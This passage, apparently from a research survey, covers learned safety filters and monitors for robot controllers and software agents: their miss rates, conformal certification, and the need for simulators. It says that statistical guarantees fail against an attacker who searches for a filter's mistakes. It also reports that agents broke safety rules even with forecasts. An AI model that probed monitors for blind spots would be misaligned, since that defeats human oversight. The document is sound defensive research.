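| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced contacts to 7% of runs with no measured loss in task performance. The other two filters reduced them further, to 4% and 1%, but mainly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

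The first filter met its 2% target overall but accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. To test whether the filters accounted for the block, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder judged both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. A world model learns to predict its own next latent, which it can do well without keeping track of a block that rarely matters.

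Overlap is only part of the explanation. It changes with the size of the cells, and a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within them. When the same small classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder's latent. How an encoder arranges information therefore matters too. These results come from one maze and one world model.

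### Detecting danger and choosing an action

A filter that detects danger well may still be poor at choosing which action to take. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) studied robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These controllers are partly random, so a filter can sample several proposed movements and choose a safe one.

Bolla's filter tested each proposal by running it half a second ahead in an exact copy of the simulator. If it predicted a violation, such as pushing the wrong object or tilting a carried one too far, it tested 15 more proposals and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two short lifting movements. The table gives the results of 200 pairs of runs, with and without the filter, for the controller π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten household tasks.

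| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| No violation | 70.5% | 94.0% |
| Task completed without a violation | 62.0% | 81.5% |

The filter reduced task success by 5 points but raised safe success, meaning completion without a violation, by 19.5 points. The share of runs that completed the task with a violation fell from 26% to 1.5%. The filter therefore lowers the success rate only if a robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the sink still counts as successful. On an easier suite, the filter raised safe success from 86.5% to 97.0%.

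Bolla then tried to replace the simulator with learned critics. Bolla measured how well they detect danger with AUROC, the probability that a critic gives a random unsafe case a higher risk than a random safe one, where chance is 0.5. Across all situations, the critics that saw the proposed action scored between 0.78 and 0.86, and a critic that saw only the situation also scored 0.86. The critics had mostly learned which situations are dangerous, and they scored only 0.55 to 0.56 when ranking the 16 proposed actions within one situation.

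Lack of data explains part of this. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals, and only those can train a critic to distinguish the two. A benchmark that pools all situations would hide the problem, because a monitor can score well on it and still be unable to predict whether braking is safer than holding speed.

A recovery policy makes filtering easier because the filter only needs to compare the proposed action with the fallback. When Bolla's filter used only the two lifting movements and no other proposals, it came within 3.5 points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-10, though task success fell by 7 points instead of 5. Both versions used the exact simulator, and on the easier suite, misplacing objects in it by about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain. The simulation also took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first proposal was unsafe,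 while the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

### What a statistical check can certify

After training, engineers can measure a filter's mistakes on fresh data and adjust its threshold. The usual method, *conformal prediction*, works for any model. Mootz and colleagues used it for their 2% target. They collected 598 unsafe actions that the filter had not trained on, ranked them by the filter's risk score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the probability that it scores below the threshold and the filter allows it is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

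This argument holds however good the filter is, because a poor filter can meet the same target by blocking more safe actions. But a lower target miss rate requires more data. A rate of 1 in 50 takes at least 49 unsafe examples, and 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999. The 1.8% is an average over all the sets of 598 actions that Mootz and colleagues might have collected. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from that average by about half a percentage point.

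The condition that old and new cases come "from the same source" matters most. Statisticians call it *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases must not change their probabilities. A filter tends to break this condition, because a new threshold changes when the recovery policy takes over and therefore which states the system visits. In the maze, the threshold came from random actions, but the filter later supervised a planner that chose its actions deliberately.

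Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, check a learned filter in two rounds. In the first, they compare the learned safety value of sampled states with the margin the recovery policy actually achieves from those states. They subtract a correction large enough to cover most of the overestimates. For example, if 95% of overestimates are below 0.8 metres, the filter's monitor requires a predicted margin above 0.8 metres. In the second round, they run the finished filter and task policy together from fresh starting states and record the smallest margin in each run. These runs include the filter's interventions, so they match what will happen in use.

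The second certificate applies only to one task policy, one filter and one range of starting states. A new task policy would visit other states, so the certificate would have to be redone with new runs. That removes some of the appeal of a filter, which is supposed to supervise any policy.

Another kind of certificate covers the learned safe set. A designer chooses a confidence level and the largest share of the set's states that may be unsafe, and the method shrinks the set until it meets that limit at the chosen confidence (*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, 2025). *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) proves that two popular ways to do this give the same guarantee. Neither identifies which states are wrongly included. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026)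 derives the further conditions on a system's geometry and dynamics that would also limit how far the estimated set can be from the true one.

Statistical guarantees against rare disasters require many test runs. Even if no run fails, it takes 2,995 independent runs to conclude with 95% confidence that at most one run in 1,000 would fail. However many runs are done, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the filter's mistakes, because the attacker's cases don't come from the same distribution as the tests.

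### Why digital agents lack a simulator

All of the strongest results above used a simulator that reported outcomes correctly. ReGuard also learned from margins measured in a simulator. Certificates need either a simulator or thousands of real runs in which failures do no harm.

Software looks like an easy case at first because engineers can copy a database, run an agent on the copy and compare it with the original. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent's tools have precisely specified inputs and that many of their failures produce error codes, so a simulator has to predict only structured data, not realistic images.

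Much of the harm is hard to simulate because it happens outside the software. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the mail server returns a success response, and so would a simulated copy of it. To recognise the failure, a simulator would have to represent who the recipient is, what they were allowed to see and what they will do with the list. A payment to a fraudster or a message that misleads a patient also produces a normal response from the software.

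A learned simulator might fill the gap. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes building simulators from logs of past interactions, partly because privacy and safety often rule out trial and error even on digital systems. But logs from careful operations contain few disasters, so the simulator would be least reliable at predicting disasters, which is what the filter most needs it for. The robot's world model was similarly unreliable with unfamiliar bags. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) recommends treating an agent's simulations as uncertain hypotheses and checking several alternatives.

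Language models that predict the consequences of actions are not yet a good substitute. Zhao and colleagues found that a predictor can have high overall accuracy and still miss many risky actions, because most actions are harmless. When every action had to be checked against a forecast first, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens on office-style tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Testing individual actions in a sandbox made the forecasts more reliable, but agents still broke safety rules later in the run.

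Trained filters are most promising for digital tasks where the software itself records the harm, such as an overdrawn account, a deleted table or an overloaded power line. A simulator can measure these outcomes directly, and engineers can run it as many times as training and certification require.
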